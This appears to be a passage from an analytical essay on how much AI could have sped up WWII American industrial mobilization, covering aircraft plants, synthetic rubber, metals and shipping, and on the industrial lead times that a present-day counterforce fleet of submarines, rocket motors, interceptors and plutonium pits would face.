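Ford also reorganized the work, agreeing in April 1943 to pass some of the production to other manufacturers. By June 1944 the plant had a third fewer workers than a year before, although production had peaked only that March. Moving work out earlier would have reduced the need for housing and new staff. Ford engineers were good at mass production but had trouble adapting car methods to airframes, and they needed more help from aircraft companies than Ford had expected.

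Other new factories were also slow to reach full production. In December 1942 Arnold told his staff that the new bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20 percent of capacity or less. The government had signed the construction contracts nearly two years earlier, and the plants were not expected to reach full operation until late 1943. According to *The Production Record*, a shortage of experienced managers and engineers was one of the main limits on the aircraft industry's expansion. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 each five years later. AI could do more to relieve a shortage of managers and engineers than to relieve a shortage of lathes.

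### Converting the car industry

Car makers had the country's best mass-production engineers and more than half a million workers, but they were slow to join the buildup because car sales were recovering after the Depression and they saw military work as riskier. In 1940 only 8 percent of their workforce had moved to defense production. They were also buying machine tools for new car models while weapons makers waited for theirs.

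The government cut car production in stages. In April 1941 Knudsen proposed a 20 percent cut, to start in August. A rival agency thought this was too little and announced a 50 percent cut without consulting Knudsen's staff. After much debate, Knudsen announced a compulsory cut of 43 percent for the year from August 1941. In January 1942 the new War Production Board decided at its first meeting to end passenger car production once the industry had filled that month's quotas. By July, about 95 percent of the industry was working on defense.

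The whole conversion took longer than those six months, because firms had already spent a year or more building war plants and designing tools. But the six months suggest that cars stayed in production longer than necessary. Knudsen's staff feared that stopping sooner would put people out of work before enough military contracts were ready. AI could have assembled the details of those contracts, which would have helped the staff choose a stopping date.

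Existing car factories could make trucks and jeeps, which resembled cars, and parts for tanks and aircraft. Assembling tanks and bombers required larger and stronger buildings, different layouts and many new machines. Estimates of how much of the car industry's capacity could be converted ranged from 15 to 50 percent, with the industry's own at the low end. Robert Patterson, the Undersecretary of War, later testified that car makers had supplied inaccurate figures. A Senate committee observed that the companies changed their view of what they could convert only after the government stopped them making cars.

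By October 1941 the companies had scheduled 62 percent of their defense work for new government-funded plants and 38 percent for converted ones. An AI with access to floor plans and tool lists could have checked the industry's claims plant by plant, and with an honest estimate, some of that work might have gone into existing buildings. But car makers had reasons to withhold the records, and before Pearl Harbor the government had little power to demand them.

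Even in a suitable building, the industry often lacked the right tools. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines. Chrysler's engine plant in Chicago, which the government ordered after Pearl Harbor, cost $173 million, including equipment, and had as much floor area as the whole aircraft engine industry had at the start of 1941. It needed more than 7,000 tools, but late in 1943 it had only three quarters of them. AI could have designed the special tools much faster, and perhaps redesigned parts so that standard tools could cut them. But the same few hundred crowded workshops would still have had to build the standard tools.

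### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American program to build atomic bombs, had some of the world's best scientists and nearly unlimited priority from the government, but it still spent most of its money and labor on construction. It had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than four fifths of that went to the production sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, and about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The project employed about 129,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, and roughly two thirds of them were building plants.

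| Plant | Work began | First results | Approximate cost to the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Oak Ridge (uranium, using magnets) | February 1943 | Early 1944 | $480 million |
| K-25, Oak Ridge (uranium, using porous barriers) | 1943 | Early 1945 | $510 million |
| Hanford (plutonium, using reactors) | Site chosen January 1943 | Reactor started September 1944; plutonium delivered February 1945 | $390 million |

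Physicists in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, and Los Alamos received plutonium from Hanford 26 months later. Scientists at Los Alamos had finished designing the uranium bomb by February 1945, but Oak Ridge did not supply enough uranium for it until July. Production, rather than design, therefore determined when the uranium bomb was ready. It is less clear whether this was true of the plutonium bomb, because its designers were still solving hard problems in early 1945.

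Better thinking could have saved time inside the plants. Builders put up K-25 before anyone had a barrier that worked well enough. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, switched to a new type, and the firm preparing to make the old one had to re-equip its factory. At Y-12 the first set of magnets failed soon after starting up in late 1943, and the manufacturer had to rebuild them. AI might have predicted some of these faults. It might also have chosen better barrier samples to test, but finding out how a barrier held up against corrosive gas for months would still have required exposing a sample to the gas.

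A smaller uranium plant at Oak Ridge, S-50, took about three months to build in the summer of 1944. Its builders copied equipment that the Navy was already testing in Philadelphia, and they could use steam from K-25's power station. Groves could have gained months by choosing the Navy's method earlier, since it had been available for some time. A country that already has working designs can build much faster than one that is inventing them, and AI could help it have complete drawings ready on the day builders start.

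### Dividing the time between thinking and building

A construction schedule includes both thinking and physical work. Making drawings is nearly all thinking, and so is sequencing, which means ordering tasks so that neither crews nor materials sit idle. Procurement is partly thinking and partly bargaining. Excavating, pouring concrete and cutting metal are physical, but people do them faster with good instructions.

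Some physical waits delay a project less than their length suggests. Engineers commonly judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, but crews can usually start building on it sooner and can work elsewhere while it hardens, so a good schedule avoids most of the delay. The machining of a large die is harder to schedule around, because the press that needs it is useless until the die arrives. Money can also speed up some of the work. After Pearl Harbor, the Army Air Forces put its plant construction on a 24-hour schedule and paid the extra cost.

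The ranges below are judgments based on the wartime cases, not measurements. They assume that AI directs human workers and has no robots.

| Work | Share of its time that AI might remove |
|---|---|
| Drawings and tool design | 70 to 90% |
| Contracts and procurement | 30 to 60% |
| Excavation, concrete and steelwork | 10 to 20% |
| Making dies and machine tools | 10 to 25% |
| Installation and testing | 20 to 40% |
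| Ramp-up | 25 to 50% |

The figure for drawings is high because most of that work needs only information. AI could not remove all of the drawing time, since engineers would still wait for the military to choose a design. The figure for dies and tools is low because machines have to cut the metal, although better cutting plans and fewer spoiled parts would help. AI could save more time in installation than in excavation because installation includes a lot of fault-finding.

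These ranges give a rough total for Willow Run. The plant took 37 months from the Army's letters to peak production: 2 months before groundbreaking, 17 from groundbreaking to the first plane, and 18 of ramp-up. Suppose the critical path through those 17 months was 4 months of drawings, 10 of making dies and tools, and 3 of installation and first assembly.

| Stage | Actual months | Months saved by AI |
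|---|---|---|
| Agreement before groundbreaking | 2 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Drawings and tool design | 4 | 2.8 to 3.6 |
| Making dies and tools | 10 | 1 to 2.5 |
| Installation and first assembly | 3 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Ramp-up | 18 | 4.5 to 9 |
| Total | 37 | 9.5 to 17.5 |

The plant would then have reached peak output after about 20 to 28 months. About half of the saving comes from ramp-up, where Willow Run did unusually badly, so a better-run factory would gain less. The split of the middle period is a guess. If drawings and die-making overlapped more than assumed, faster drawings would have saved less.

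The estimate also assumes that only Willow Run had AI. If all manufacturers had finished their drawings three months early in 1941, they would have lost most of that time waiting in the toolmakers' backlog, as in the pump-housing plant example.

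## Which shortages of materials, energy and transport were hardest to overcome?

Even a finished factory with trained workers needs a steady supply of metal, power and rubber. A country can use its stockpiles until they run out. It can produce more, which usually means building more mines and plants. It can also import what it lacks, but an enemy may cut the route. American officials tried all three for rubber.

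### How the United States lost its rubber

The United States used about 781,000 long tons of natural rubber in 1941 (a long ton is 2,240 pounds) and grew almost none. Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon held the plantations that had supplied 97 percent of American rubber. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026) reports that the producers still open to the Allies in Africa, South America and Mexico could have covered only two weeks of American use. The American stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,000 long tons, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate.

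Many officials had expected the rubber supply to be cut off, but Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agencies, thought this unlikely and held out for lower prices. In the summer of 1941 the Navy and the Maritime Commission wanted ships carrying rubber to unload in San Francisco so that they could return to Asia sooner. Jones would not pay to send the rubber east by rail, so the ships went on through the Panama Canal to New York, and less rubber reached the country.

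American plants made about 1.34 million long tons of synthetic rubber during the war. Field estimates that stockpiling the same amount of natural rubber would have cost $780 million, with about $600 million for the rubber at prewar prices and $180 million for storage. The synthetic plants cost $700 million to build and roughly $1.46 billion to run for two years. Field assumes that the price of natural rubber would have stayed at 20 cents a pound because growers had spare capacity. But the extra purchases would have exceeded a year of American imports, and ships were scarce, so the true cost would probably have been higher. Stored rubber also deteriorates after three to five years. Stockpiling still looks cheaper, and it would have avoided the risk that the plants would not work.

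### Alcohol or petroleum

Buna S, the main synthetic rubber, required three kinds of plant. One made butadiene, a gas, another made styrene, a liquid, and a third combined the two by polymerization. Butadiene was the hardest part and took about half of the government's investment. Chemists could make it from petroleum or from alcohol distilled from grain or molasses.

Econlib's *Wartime Economic Planning* argues for making butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from alcohol rather than petroleum. Distillers had idle equipment, so using alcohol would have taken less of the scarce machinery and construction labor. Firms had made butadiene from alcohol for years, while the petroleum methods still had problems to solve and used some of the ingredients that refineries needed for aviation gasoline. But the big oil companies favored petroleum, and the program relied mainly on it. Alcohol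 was also short in 1944, when the country needed about 10 million gallons more than its supply of 604 million and drew the difference from stocks.

The alcohol plants did better than planners expected. At Institute, West Virginia, the largest of the government's rubber complexes, the butadiene plant made 131,000 tons in 1944, according to Woomer in an encyclopedia of the state. Buna S is roughly three quarters butadiene, so that was enough to make about 175,000 tons of rubber. TIME's *Here Comes Synthetic* gives the neighboring rubber plant's capacity as 90,000 tons.

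Companies also quarreled over their shares of the work. According to TIME's *The Die Is Cast*, oil refiners resented giving the later stages to rubber companies, chemical firms did not want to share secrets with oil firms, and small rubber companies thought the four largest were taking too much. Nobody in Washington had the authority to settle these disputes. The economist Robert Solo later called the program a wasteful tug of war, according to the Library of Congress guide *Technical Reports and Standards*.

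### Time lost to disputes and time spent building

In August 1942 President Roosevelt asked the financier Bernard Baruch and the presidents of Harvard and MIT to investigate the rubber shortage. Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, compared supply with demand up to January 1944. The country had 578,000 long tons in stock and expected to import 53,000. The armed forces and other essential users needed 842,000, even with no tires for passenger cars, so synthetic plants had to supply at least 211,000. The committee hoped they would produce 425,000 by the end of 1943, but warned that a delay of as little as 120 days could cut this by more than half.

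Quarterly figures in Gropman give these yearly totals, in long tons:

| Year | Natural rubber imports | Synthetic rubber output |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 949,000 | 8,000 |
| 1942 | 283,000 | 22,000 |
| 1943 | 55,000 | 232,000 |
| 1944 | 108,000 | 763,000 |
| 1945 (partly estimated) | 134,000 | 945,000 |

From July 1942 to December 1943 the plants made about 245,000 tons, just above the committee's minimum and far below its hopes. The country got through partly by driving less. The committee recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which it expected to make tires last nearly 40 percent longer, and a cut in average driving from 6,700 miles a year to 5,000. It wanted gasoline rationed everywhere, even where it was plentiful, because this was the only reliable way to save tires.

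Synthetic rubber output rose enormously, and the program is usually considered a triumph, but Field argues that it did not end the rubber shortage because manufacturers still had to blend natural rubber into almost every product. The War Production Board acknowledged that large tires required natural rubber and that the stock of it fell from 140,000 long tons to 96,000 during 1944. Field thinks the country would have run out of natural rubber if the war had continued into 1946.

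The delay before the plants reached high output falls into three periods:

| Period | Main activity | Length |
|---|---|---|
| February to December 1941 | Jones has canceled a plan based on an oil company's proposal; firms prepare only small demonstration plants | 9 months |
| December 1941 to March 1943 | Officials and companies settle processes and contracts; builders put up the first big plants | 16 months |
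| April 1943 to spring 1944 | More plants open, and output climbs to about 200,000 tons a quarter | 13 months |

A bad decision wasted most of the first period. If the program had started nine months earlier and grown at the same pace, the country would have had about 550,000 more tons by the end of 1943. This is an upper limit because the canceled plan might have been smaller and the technology was less ready then.

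Disputes and construction overlapped in the second period, so they are harder to separate. Conant and colleagues blamed indecision, conflicts of authority and the failure to use known alcohol processes, and criticized officials for not seeking advice from the Soviet Union, a leading producer of synthetic rubber. They also recommended against replacing approved processes with new ones. Some of the later conflict came from a real shortage of equipment. The rubber plants competed with the Army and Navy for materials, and TIME reported that the government at one point let the program build less than half the capacity the committee had wanted.

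Construction was fast. At Institute, builders started the polymerization units in August 1942 and had them running seven months later. At the peak, nearly 7,000 people worked there in 12-hour shifts, around the clock, seven days a week. The designers had little experience to rely on, and TIME's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* described engineers planning huge plants from small laboratory experiments.

The same ranges used for Willow Run give a rough idea of how much time AI could have saved after Pearl Harbor. If drawings, contracts and choosing processes took 4 of the 16 months in the second period, AI might have removed half to four fifths of that time, 10 to 25 percent of the other 12 months, and 25 to 50 percent of the ramp-up. The total saving would be about 6 to 13 months out of 29, or less if the plants had then waited for the same pumps, valves and steel.

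### Aluminum and the power to make it

Refiners purify bauxite, the ore of aluminum, and smelters pass a large electric current through it to separate the metal. In 1938 a single company made all of America's new aluminum, and its smelters could produce 300 million pounds a year. Output reached 1.8 billion pounds in 1943. The government's building program eventually raised capacity to 2.3 billion pounds, 42 percent of the world total, but by then aircraft makers needed less. Operators closed about half of the country's capacity during 1944.

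The expansion to peak output took about four years, though much of the early delay came before the country was at war. Production of magnesium, another light metal, expanded faster. In the week after Pearl Harbor, officials decided to raise capacity to about 49 million pounds a month. Output reached 42 million in January 1944, about two years later.

Smelters used about 20,000 kilowatt-hours per ton of aluminum. At that rate, the 900,000 tons made in 1943 took 18 billion kilowatt-hours, or about 8 percent of the electricity American utilities generated that year. Officials had to find this power while the Manhattan Project and thousands of new factories were connecting to the grid.

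The United States found most of the extra electricity it needed without building many power stations. In 1942 the War Production Board stopped work on all but the most urgent ones because it needed their skilled builders elsewhere. Power companies joined their systems into large pools so that those with spare power could supply those that were short. Generation rose by about three quarters between 1939 and 1944, while capacity rose by only 26 percent. The Board thought that setting clocks forward all year also avoided the need for about a million kilowatts of new capacity.

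The country could do this because many generators had stood idle for much of the day or year. Running them harder reduced this spare capacity. The summer lull in demand disappeared, so operators postponed repairs, and in 1944 the Board approved new stations partly to let them catch up. An AI-run buildup could manage a power grid better, but it would gain less where the grid is already busy, as it is today in some areas with many data centers.

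### Copper and steel

Copper went into cartridges, shells, wiring and almost everything electrical. American mines produced more than a million tons a year in 1942 and 1943, but less than 800,000 in 1945. In *Strategic Materials in World War II*, Morgan (1983), a specialist at the Bureau of Mines, explains that mines could not keep up their early pace because they lost skilled workers, lacked machinery and had opened up too little new ore.

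Officials tried many ways to get more copper. They practically stopped gold mining, hoping its workers would move to copper, and the Army released 2,800 copper miners in 1942. The government paid mines a higher price for copper, lead and zinc produced above their quotas, which made poorer ore worth digging. These premiums cost $64 million in 1943 and $82 million in 1944. By then the Board was using them mainly to keep output from falling.

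Scrap supplied about 45 percent of the copper available in 1944. Shipments of used cartridge and artillery cases from the battlefields more than doubled that year, but the mills' demand grew faster. Once the Allied armies began advancing quickly, they needed their transport for supplies and sent back less scrap. Imports and reduced use covered the rest of the gap. Manufacturers replaced copper with steel, plastic, aluminum and silver from the government's reserves, and the Mint made pennies from zinc-coated steel.

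Steel output grew more slowly than aluminum output because it started from a much larger base. Mills made about 89 million tons in 1944, a third more than in 1940. Several new steel facilities were complete at the beginning of 1944, too late for the worst shortage in 1942, and the Board chose not to start them because existing mills could meet demand.

Cutting civilian use freed a lot of metal. According to Gropman, the metal in an average new home fell from 8,300 pounds before the war to 3,200 by mid-1942, as builders lightened their designs and used other materials. But after officials had stopped car production and reduced the metal in houses, there was less civilian use left to cut.

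Steel mills were also using up their stocks. In 1944 they consumed about 7 million tons more iron ore than the country supplied, making up the difference from reserves. By December their stocks of coking coal, which they needed to make iron, were dangerously low.

### How substitution moved shortages around

Lead was plentiful early in the war, so manufacturers used it in place of tin, zinc and aluminum. The government's stock then fell from 265,000 tons in April 1943 to 90,000 at the end of 1944, about one month's supply, and officials had to restrict civilian use. Lumber also became scarce as builders used it in place of metal and loggers left for better-paid jobs. By 1944, employment in lumbering was 27 percent below its prewar average.

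Toluene improved aviation gasoline, but it was also needed to make TNT. When demand for explosives jumped in late 1944, refiners turned to a substitute made from benzene, which the rubber program also needed to make styrene. A planner who looked only at gasoline would have solved that shortage by worsening another. AI could trace these connections across hundreds of materials much faster than people could, but it would still need to find a substitute that was not already scarce.

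Labor and transport could sometimes substitute for each other. Early in the war the United States sent its allies finished or semifinished steel, because it took up less space in scarce ships. When shipping became more plentiful in 1944, it switched to ingots, which took fewer hours to make. Field notes that German submarines nearly cut off tanker deliveries to the East Coast, though the oil fields were safe. The United States could build ships faster than its enemies sank them, and it could lay pipelines over land that no enemy could reach. Germany and Japan could not protect their supplies in the same way.

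### Germany's coal, fuel and railways

Germany had a great deal of coal but little oil, so it built plants that turned coal into gasoline under high pressure. It also needed coal for steel, electricity and synthetic rubber. The railways that carried most of the coal also ran mainly on it. Germany's output of combat munitions still rose from $6 billion in 1941 to $17 billion in 1944, according to the estimates Gropman reproduces. German aircraft makers also became more productive with practice and new equipment.

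After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study, examined German records and interviewed German officials. Its summary report on Europe (1945) found that Germany's synthetic fuel plants made an average of 316,000 tons a month before Allied bombers began attacking them heavily in May 1944, but only 17,000 tons that September. Their output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. German factories delivered more fighters that month than ever before, but the air force had too little fuel to train new pilots properly or to fly many of the planes.

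In September the bombers also turned to the railways. The number of freight cars loaded each week fell from about 900,000 in August to a little over 200,000 by early March 1945. Coal piled up at the mines in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, while factories and power stations elsewhere ran out.

Researchers disagree about which limit mattered first. The Survey gave the attack on transport the largest role in the final collapse of the economy, and the attack on oil the largest role in disabling the air force. Alfred Mierzejewski's *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944–1945* (1988) also puts the railways first, because without them Germany could not use the coal it had mined. Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), emphasizes an earlier limit, arguing that shortages of steel and coal held back arms production for years and that British bombing of the Ruhr stopped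 its growth for much of 1943. The accounts differ partly because Tooze explains why output did not grow faster, while Mierzejewski explains why it collapsed.

Better planning might have helped Germany use its steel more efficiently, and an AI could have rerouted trains within minutes of an air raid. But rerouting works only while other lines are open, and by early 1945 bombers had damaged so many rail yards and bridges that the Ruhr was almost cut off.

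### Japan's ships, oil and bauxite

Japan imported all of its bauxite, most of its oil, and much of its iron ore and coking coal. It went to war partly to seize these materials in Southeast Asia, and then had to carry them home by sea. A cargo ship traveling at 10 knots takes about 12 days to cover the roughly 2,900 nautical miles from Singapore to Yokohama, so a round trip takes about a month with loading and unloading.

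The Survey's summary report on the Pacific war (1946) estimated that Japan began the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping and gained about 4 million more by building, capturing or requisitioning ships. The Allies sank or seriously damaged about 8.9 million tons, more than half of it with submarines. Oil imports started falling in the second half of 1943 and had stopped by April 1945. Bauxite imports fell from 136,000 tons in the second quarter of 1944 to 30,000 in the third.

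Japan's output of combat munitions still rose from $4.5 billion in 1943 to $6 billion in 1944, because factories were using materials that had already arrived. The Survey concluded that by August 1945 the loss of imports alone would have cut war production to 40 to 50 percent below its 1944 peak, even without the bombing of Japan's factories.

The Survey stressed the sinkings, but Mark Parillo's *The Japanese Merchant Marine in World War II* (1993) also blames the way Japan ran and protected its ships. The army, the navy and the civilian economy had separate fleets. An army ship might carry troops south and come back empty while a civilian ship sailed south empty to fetch ore. On this view, shipping was a bottleneck before submarines had sunk most of the fleet.

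AI could have helped by scheduling cargo for both legs of a voyage, since a ship that sails empty one way carries only half of what it could. It could also have organized convoys and chosen safer routes. But the army and navy would have had to give up control of their ships, and once most of the fleet was lost, even a perfect schedule could not have moved more than the remaining ships could carry.

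### What AI could change

AI might find substitute materials faster by predicting which alloys or plastics are worth testing. It might also have helped choose between alcohol and petroleum by checking the companies' claims and estimating when each type of plant would start operating. Engineers could then have tested the most promising processes first, but they would still have needed to run each catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction) for weeks to see how long it lasted.

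Lighter designs could save a lot of metal where engineers have never had much reason to economize, but would save less where they have, as in aircraft. Lighter designs would also come too late for weapons already in production, unless manufacturers accepted another design change.

Better process control offers smaller gains for metals like aluminum. If AI had cut the electricity needed per ton by 5 percent in 1943, the same power would have made about 47,000 more tons, a useful amount but far less than the new smelters added. After eight decades of improvements, a modern smelter still needs more than half as much electricity per ton as a wartime one. Chemistry also sets a minimum electricity requirement that no control system can reduce.

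Some processes take a fixed time. Guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, could have become a major domestic source within a few years. Conant and colleagues warned in September 1942 that the program would lose a year unless the government lifted a legal limit on planting within a month. AI could have drafted the new law in an afternoon and worked out where to plant, but the shrubs would still have needed years to grow.

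AI might make new ore deposits easier to find. British soil scientists discovered Jamaica's bauxite by accident while trying to increase food production there, according to Morgan. An AI that searched old soil and geological surveys might have found it earlier. Miners would still have had to dig it up, and ships would still have had to carry it through waters where submarines were sinking them.

AI would probably help most by giving earlier warning, but a warning is useful only if officials act on it. Simple arithmetic could have disproved the February 1941 claim that the country had a three-year supply of rubber. Many people at the time thought the stock was too small, but Jones disagreed. Unlike American officials in 1941, a government planning its own buildup can choose when to start. It could spend several years buying copper, rare metals and fuel first, which would keep some shortages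 from delaying the buildup, but such large purchases might alert its rivals.

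## What would a counterforce fleet require from industry today?

A government that had stockpiled copper and fuel would still have to build the weapons. In the 1940s, car makers could switch to making trucks and tank parts, but today's submarines and long-range missiles come from a few specialized yards and plants. Most of the figures below are American because Congress and its auditors publish detailed records. They show what industry can make and are not evidence that the United States plans such a fleet.

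### What the fleet would have to do

Nuclear states keep many of their missiles in hardened underground silos and hide others at sea and on mobile launchers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia has about a dozen ballistic missile submarines and a little over 300 land-based intercontinental missiles. China has six such submarines and has dug about 320 new silos.

An attacker would need different equipment for each kind of target. Hitting silos takes accurate long-range missiles, which need large rocket motors and nuclear warheads. Searching for mobile launchers takes satellites, and searching for missile submarines takes attack submarines, uncrewed undersea vehicles and underwater sensors. The attacker would also need interceptors to try to stop the surviving missiles.

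### Current output and lead times

American yards finish little more than one attack submarine a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). Each takes 9 to 10 years to build, Labs (2026) of the Congressional Budget Office told Congress in *Challenges Facing the Navy’s and Coast Guard’s Shipbuilding Programs*. Missiles take less time, but Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, expects interceptors ordered under the 2027 budget to start arriving only in 2029. Production targets for missiles come from *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* by the Washington research institute CSIS, and the satellite count comes from *Strengthening America’s space supply chain* by the consultancy PwC. Liang (2026), in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, describes plans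 to make more plutonium pits, the metal cores of nuclear weapons.

| Equipment | Recent US output | Lead time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack submarines | 1.1 to 1.2 a year | 9 to 10 years to build | 2 a year, then 2.33 |
| Large solid rocket motors | No public annual figure | About 3 years from first design to final design review | New buildings and casting pits |
| THAAD interceptors | 96 a year | 2027 order starts arriving in mid-2029 | 400 a year |
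| Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptors | 600 to 650 a year | 2027 order starts arriving in May 2029 | 2,000 a year by 2030 |
| SM-3 interceptors | 214 requested for 2027 | 36 to 39 months to first delivery | 2 to 4 times the current rate |
| Satellites | 3,708 objects launched in 2025 | No public average | No single target |
| Large uncrewed undersea vehicles | A handful in total | First program at least 3 years late | No public rate |
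| Plutonium pits | Still equipping for 30 a year | Second plant due between late 2031 and mid-2035 | 60 a year by the end of 2028 |

Reliable Chinese production figures are scarce. PwC counts 4,510 objects launched worldwide in 2025, of which countries other than the United States, including China, launched about 800. In its 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon projected that the country's submarine fleet would grow from about 60 boats to 80 by 2035, but those figures include diesel-electric boats and don't show how many new boats replace old ones. It also projected that China's warheads would increase from more than 600 in 2024 to more than 1,000 by 2030, or roughly 70 a year. China may therefore already be adding warheads about as fast as the United States hopes to make new pits in 2028.

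### Submarines

Submarine yards are short of skilled workers and certain components, as American war plants were in 1944. Labs thinks workforce problems are probably the biggest cause of recent delays, because a generation of experienced shipyard workers has retired and yards have trouble hiring and keeping new ones. About 70 percent of the firms that supply critical submarine components have no competitor. Defense Daily's *SecNav Describes Virginia-Class Sub Delays, Projects On Target By 2029* lists late turbine generators as one cause of delay.

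The two yards that can build nuclear-powered submarines used to build them faster. In the 2000s they took 5 to 6 years per submarine, and the Navy told Congress in 2025 that they once built nearly 1.9 attack submarines a year for about three years. So the country may not need new shipyards to recover much of the lost output. But the yards are now also building a new class of ballistic missile submarine, and the submarine tonnage under construction has grown by more than 70 percent since 2014.

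Money alone has not fixed the delays in submarine construction. The Navy's investment, including funds planned through 2028, comes to nearly $10 billion, yet Labs found that the delays grew slightly between 2025 and 2026. According to 19FortyFive, a defense commentary site, the Navy's chief told Congress in May 2026 that yards would not reach two attack submarines a year until around 2032. In 2024 the target date was 2028. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has asked the Defense Department to work out the full cost and schedule of reaching that rate.

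AI could coach new welders, catch faulty work sooner and warn of late parts. But today's yards would gain less from practice than wartime yards did, because the Navy has bought only 41 boats of the current class since 1998, while wartime yards built thousands of Liberty ships. If labor per boat falls 20 percent each time cumulative output doubles, the next 20 percent cut would take another 41 boats, or about 20 years at two a year.

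Faster repairs would add ready submarines sooner than new construction would. In 2024 the Navy had 47 attack submarines on average, but 16 were in major maintenance or waiting for it. If the Navy met its goal of having only a fifth of the fleet in maintenance, about 38 boats would be ready instead of 31. Building seven new boats would take about six years at current production rates. The maintenance delays come mostly from too few workers and too little space at four government shipyards. AI could help with planning and training there, but not with the shortage of dry docks.

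### Rocket motors and interceptors

A solid rocket motor is a strong case filled with propellant, which workers mix, pour in and let harden. Nearly every large American missile and interceptor uses such motors, and many motor makers rely on the same suppliers. GAO's *Solid Rocket Motors* reported in 2017 that, by one estimate, the number of suppliers had fallen from 5,000 to 1,000 in 20 years.

Only one American company makes ammonium perchlorate, a key ingredient of solid rocket propellant, according to Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026). A firm that hopes to become the second source of a common binder, which holds the propellant together, expects to need 18 to 24 months after it receives funding to qualify its product. Some nozzles take 7 to 10 months to obtain. In October 2025, an explosion at a Tennessee plant that supplied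 the industry killed 16 people.

A disarming force would need solid propellant for both its long-range missiles and its interceptors, so a shortage of one ingredient could delay both. The closest wartime parallel is synthetic rubber, which depended on a few chemicals that other programs also needed.

New ingredients also require new tests. Propellants contain 10 to 12 carefully balanced ingredients, and if a supplier of one closes, engineers may have to redevelop the propellant, then requalify the motor and even the whole missile. In 2025 the motor maker Nammo learned that its only supplier of one ingredient was going out of business. AI could monitor suppliers for such closures and predict which replacements are worth trying, but engineers would still have to test-fire the motors. A government could skip some tests to save time, as wartime shipyards accepted lower quality for speed, but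 some motors might then fail.

Design looks easier to speed up. NASASpaceflight (2025) reports that Northrop Grumman went from a blank page to the final design review of a test motor in eight months, instead of the usual three years. The company also used robots and 3D-printed tools to build the motor. But the motor was only about half a meter wide, similar to those in interceptors, and was a demonstration rather than a replacement for an existing motor.

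Intercontinental missiles need much larger motors, which require larger casting pits and test stands. The U.S. Air Force's *Sentinel ICBM achieves modernization milestone with stage-one solid rocket motor test* describes a full-scale firing in March 2025 of the first stage of America's next land-based intercontinental missile. Northrop Grumman says it is already making the motors for the first five test flights. The company has spent more than $1 billion on its motor plants and is adding two casting pits in Utah. AI without robots could do little to speed up work on the pits, since crews have to dig and equip them.

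Some component makers have expanded quickly once they had the right tools. Breaking Defense reports that after the motor maker L3Harris paid for new tooling, a supplier of motor cases raised its monthly output by 1,000 percent, or elevenfold. The figure is the company's own and is hard to judge without the starting level. Anduril, a newer defense firm, noticed that one of its nozzle suppliers had machines that could also make cases, and taught it how. AI could search for such unused machines across thousands of firms.

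A missile order can take years to fill even when the factory exists. Park estimates that an order for the JASSM, a long-range cruise missile, takes about 53 months. The government needs about 6 months to sign a contract, the first missile arrives 36 months later, and the rest of the batch takes another 11 months. AI might shorten the contract stage. The 36 months include time spent waiting for parts and for other customers' orders, so moving one order forward would often delay another.

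Planned growth is also slow by wartime standards. Raising Patriot output from 600 to 2,000 between 2026 and 2030 would require growth of about 1.35x a year, compared with 2.8x for American fighters after the wartime shock. Defense One (2026) reports that a Northrop plant has doubled its annual motor output since 2021, which is growth of about 1.15x a year.

Congress has not yet approved all the money. CSIS notes that 92 percent of the Patriot interceptors requested for 2027 depend on a bill that may not pass. Aircraft makers in 1940 hesitated to build factories before the government committed itself, but companies today are taking some of that risk. Those that signed framework agreements, which set production goals but do not guarantee funding, spent 31 percent more on plant and equipment in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

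Most of this expansion would do little against intercontinental missiles, because Patriot and THAAD interceptors defend against shorter-range ones. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for intercontinental missiles. A newer version of the SM-3 also hit an intercontinental-type target in a 2020 test, and the Pentagon asked for 136 of that version for 2027. If each interceptor had a 50 percent chance of success, a defender firing four at each of 100 warheads would use 400 interceptors and still miss about six warheads. Decoys, or a flaw shared by all the interceptors, would make the result worse.

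### Plutonium and uranium

Nuclear materials have the most direct link to the 1940s, because an 80-year-old building at Oak Ridge still processes uranium for warhead components and supplies material for the Navy's fuel (GAO 2025). Its replacement is nearly $4 billion over budget and eight years behind schedule. Submarine reactors use the same uranium supply, so delays could affect submarines as well as warheads.

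The Manhattan Project built its main plants in about two years each, with nearly unlimited priority and far looser safety rules. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) examined 28 major construction projects run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which makes American warheads. Among the 16 with approved schedules, delays totaled 30 years by June 2025, compared with 9 years in 2023. The average delay was about two years per project, and two buildings at the uranium plant accounted for 40 percent of the total. Officials often blamed poor management by contractors, poor work by suppliers or rising costs. AI could probably improve management more easily than it could speed up welding pipes for radioactive material.

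The same is true of plutonium. Los Alamos had trouble obtaining gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets for handling radioactive material. The agency now wants the laboratory to make 60 pits a year by the end of 2028 and to be able to reach 100. Salem (2026), in *Williams*, reports that the agency's head said in August that the laboratory was speeding up production. The second plant, in South Carolina, is still in early construction, and Arms Control Today's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026) reports a provisional cost of $25 billion.

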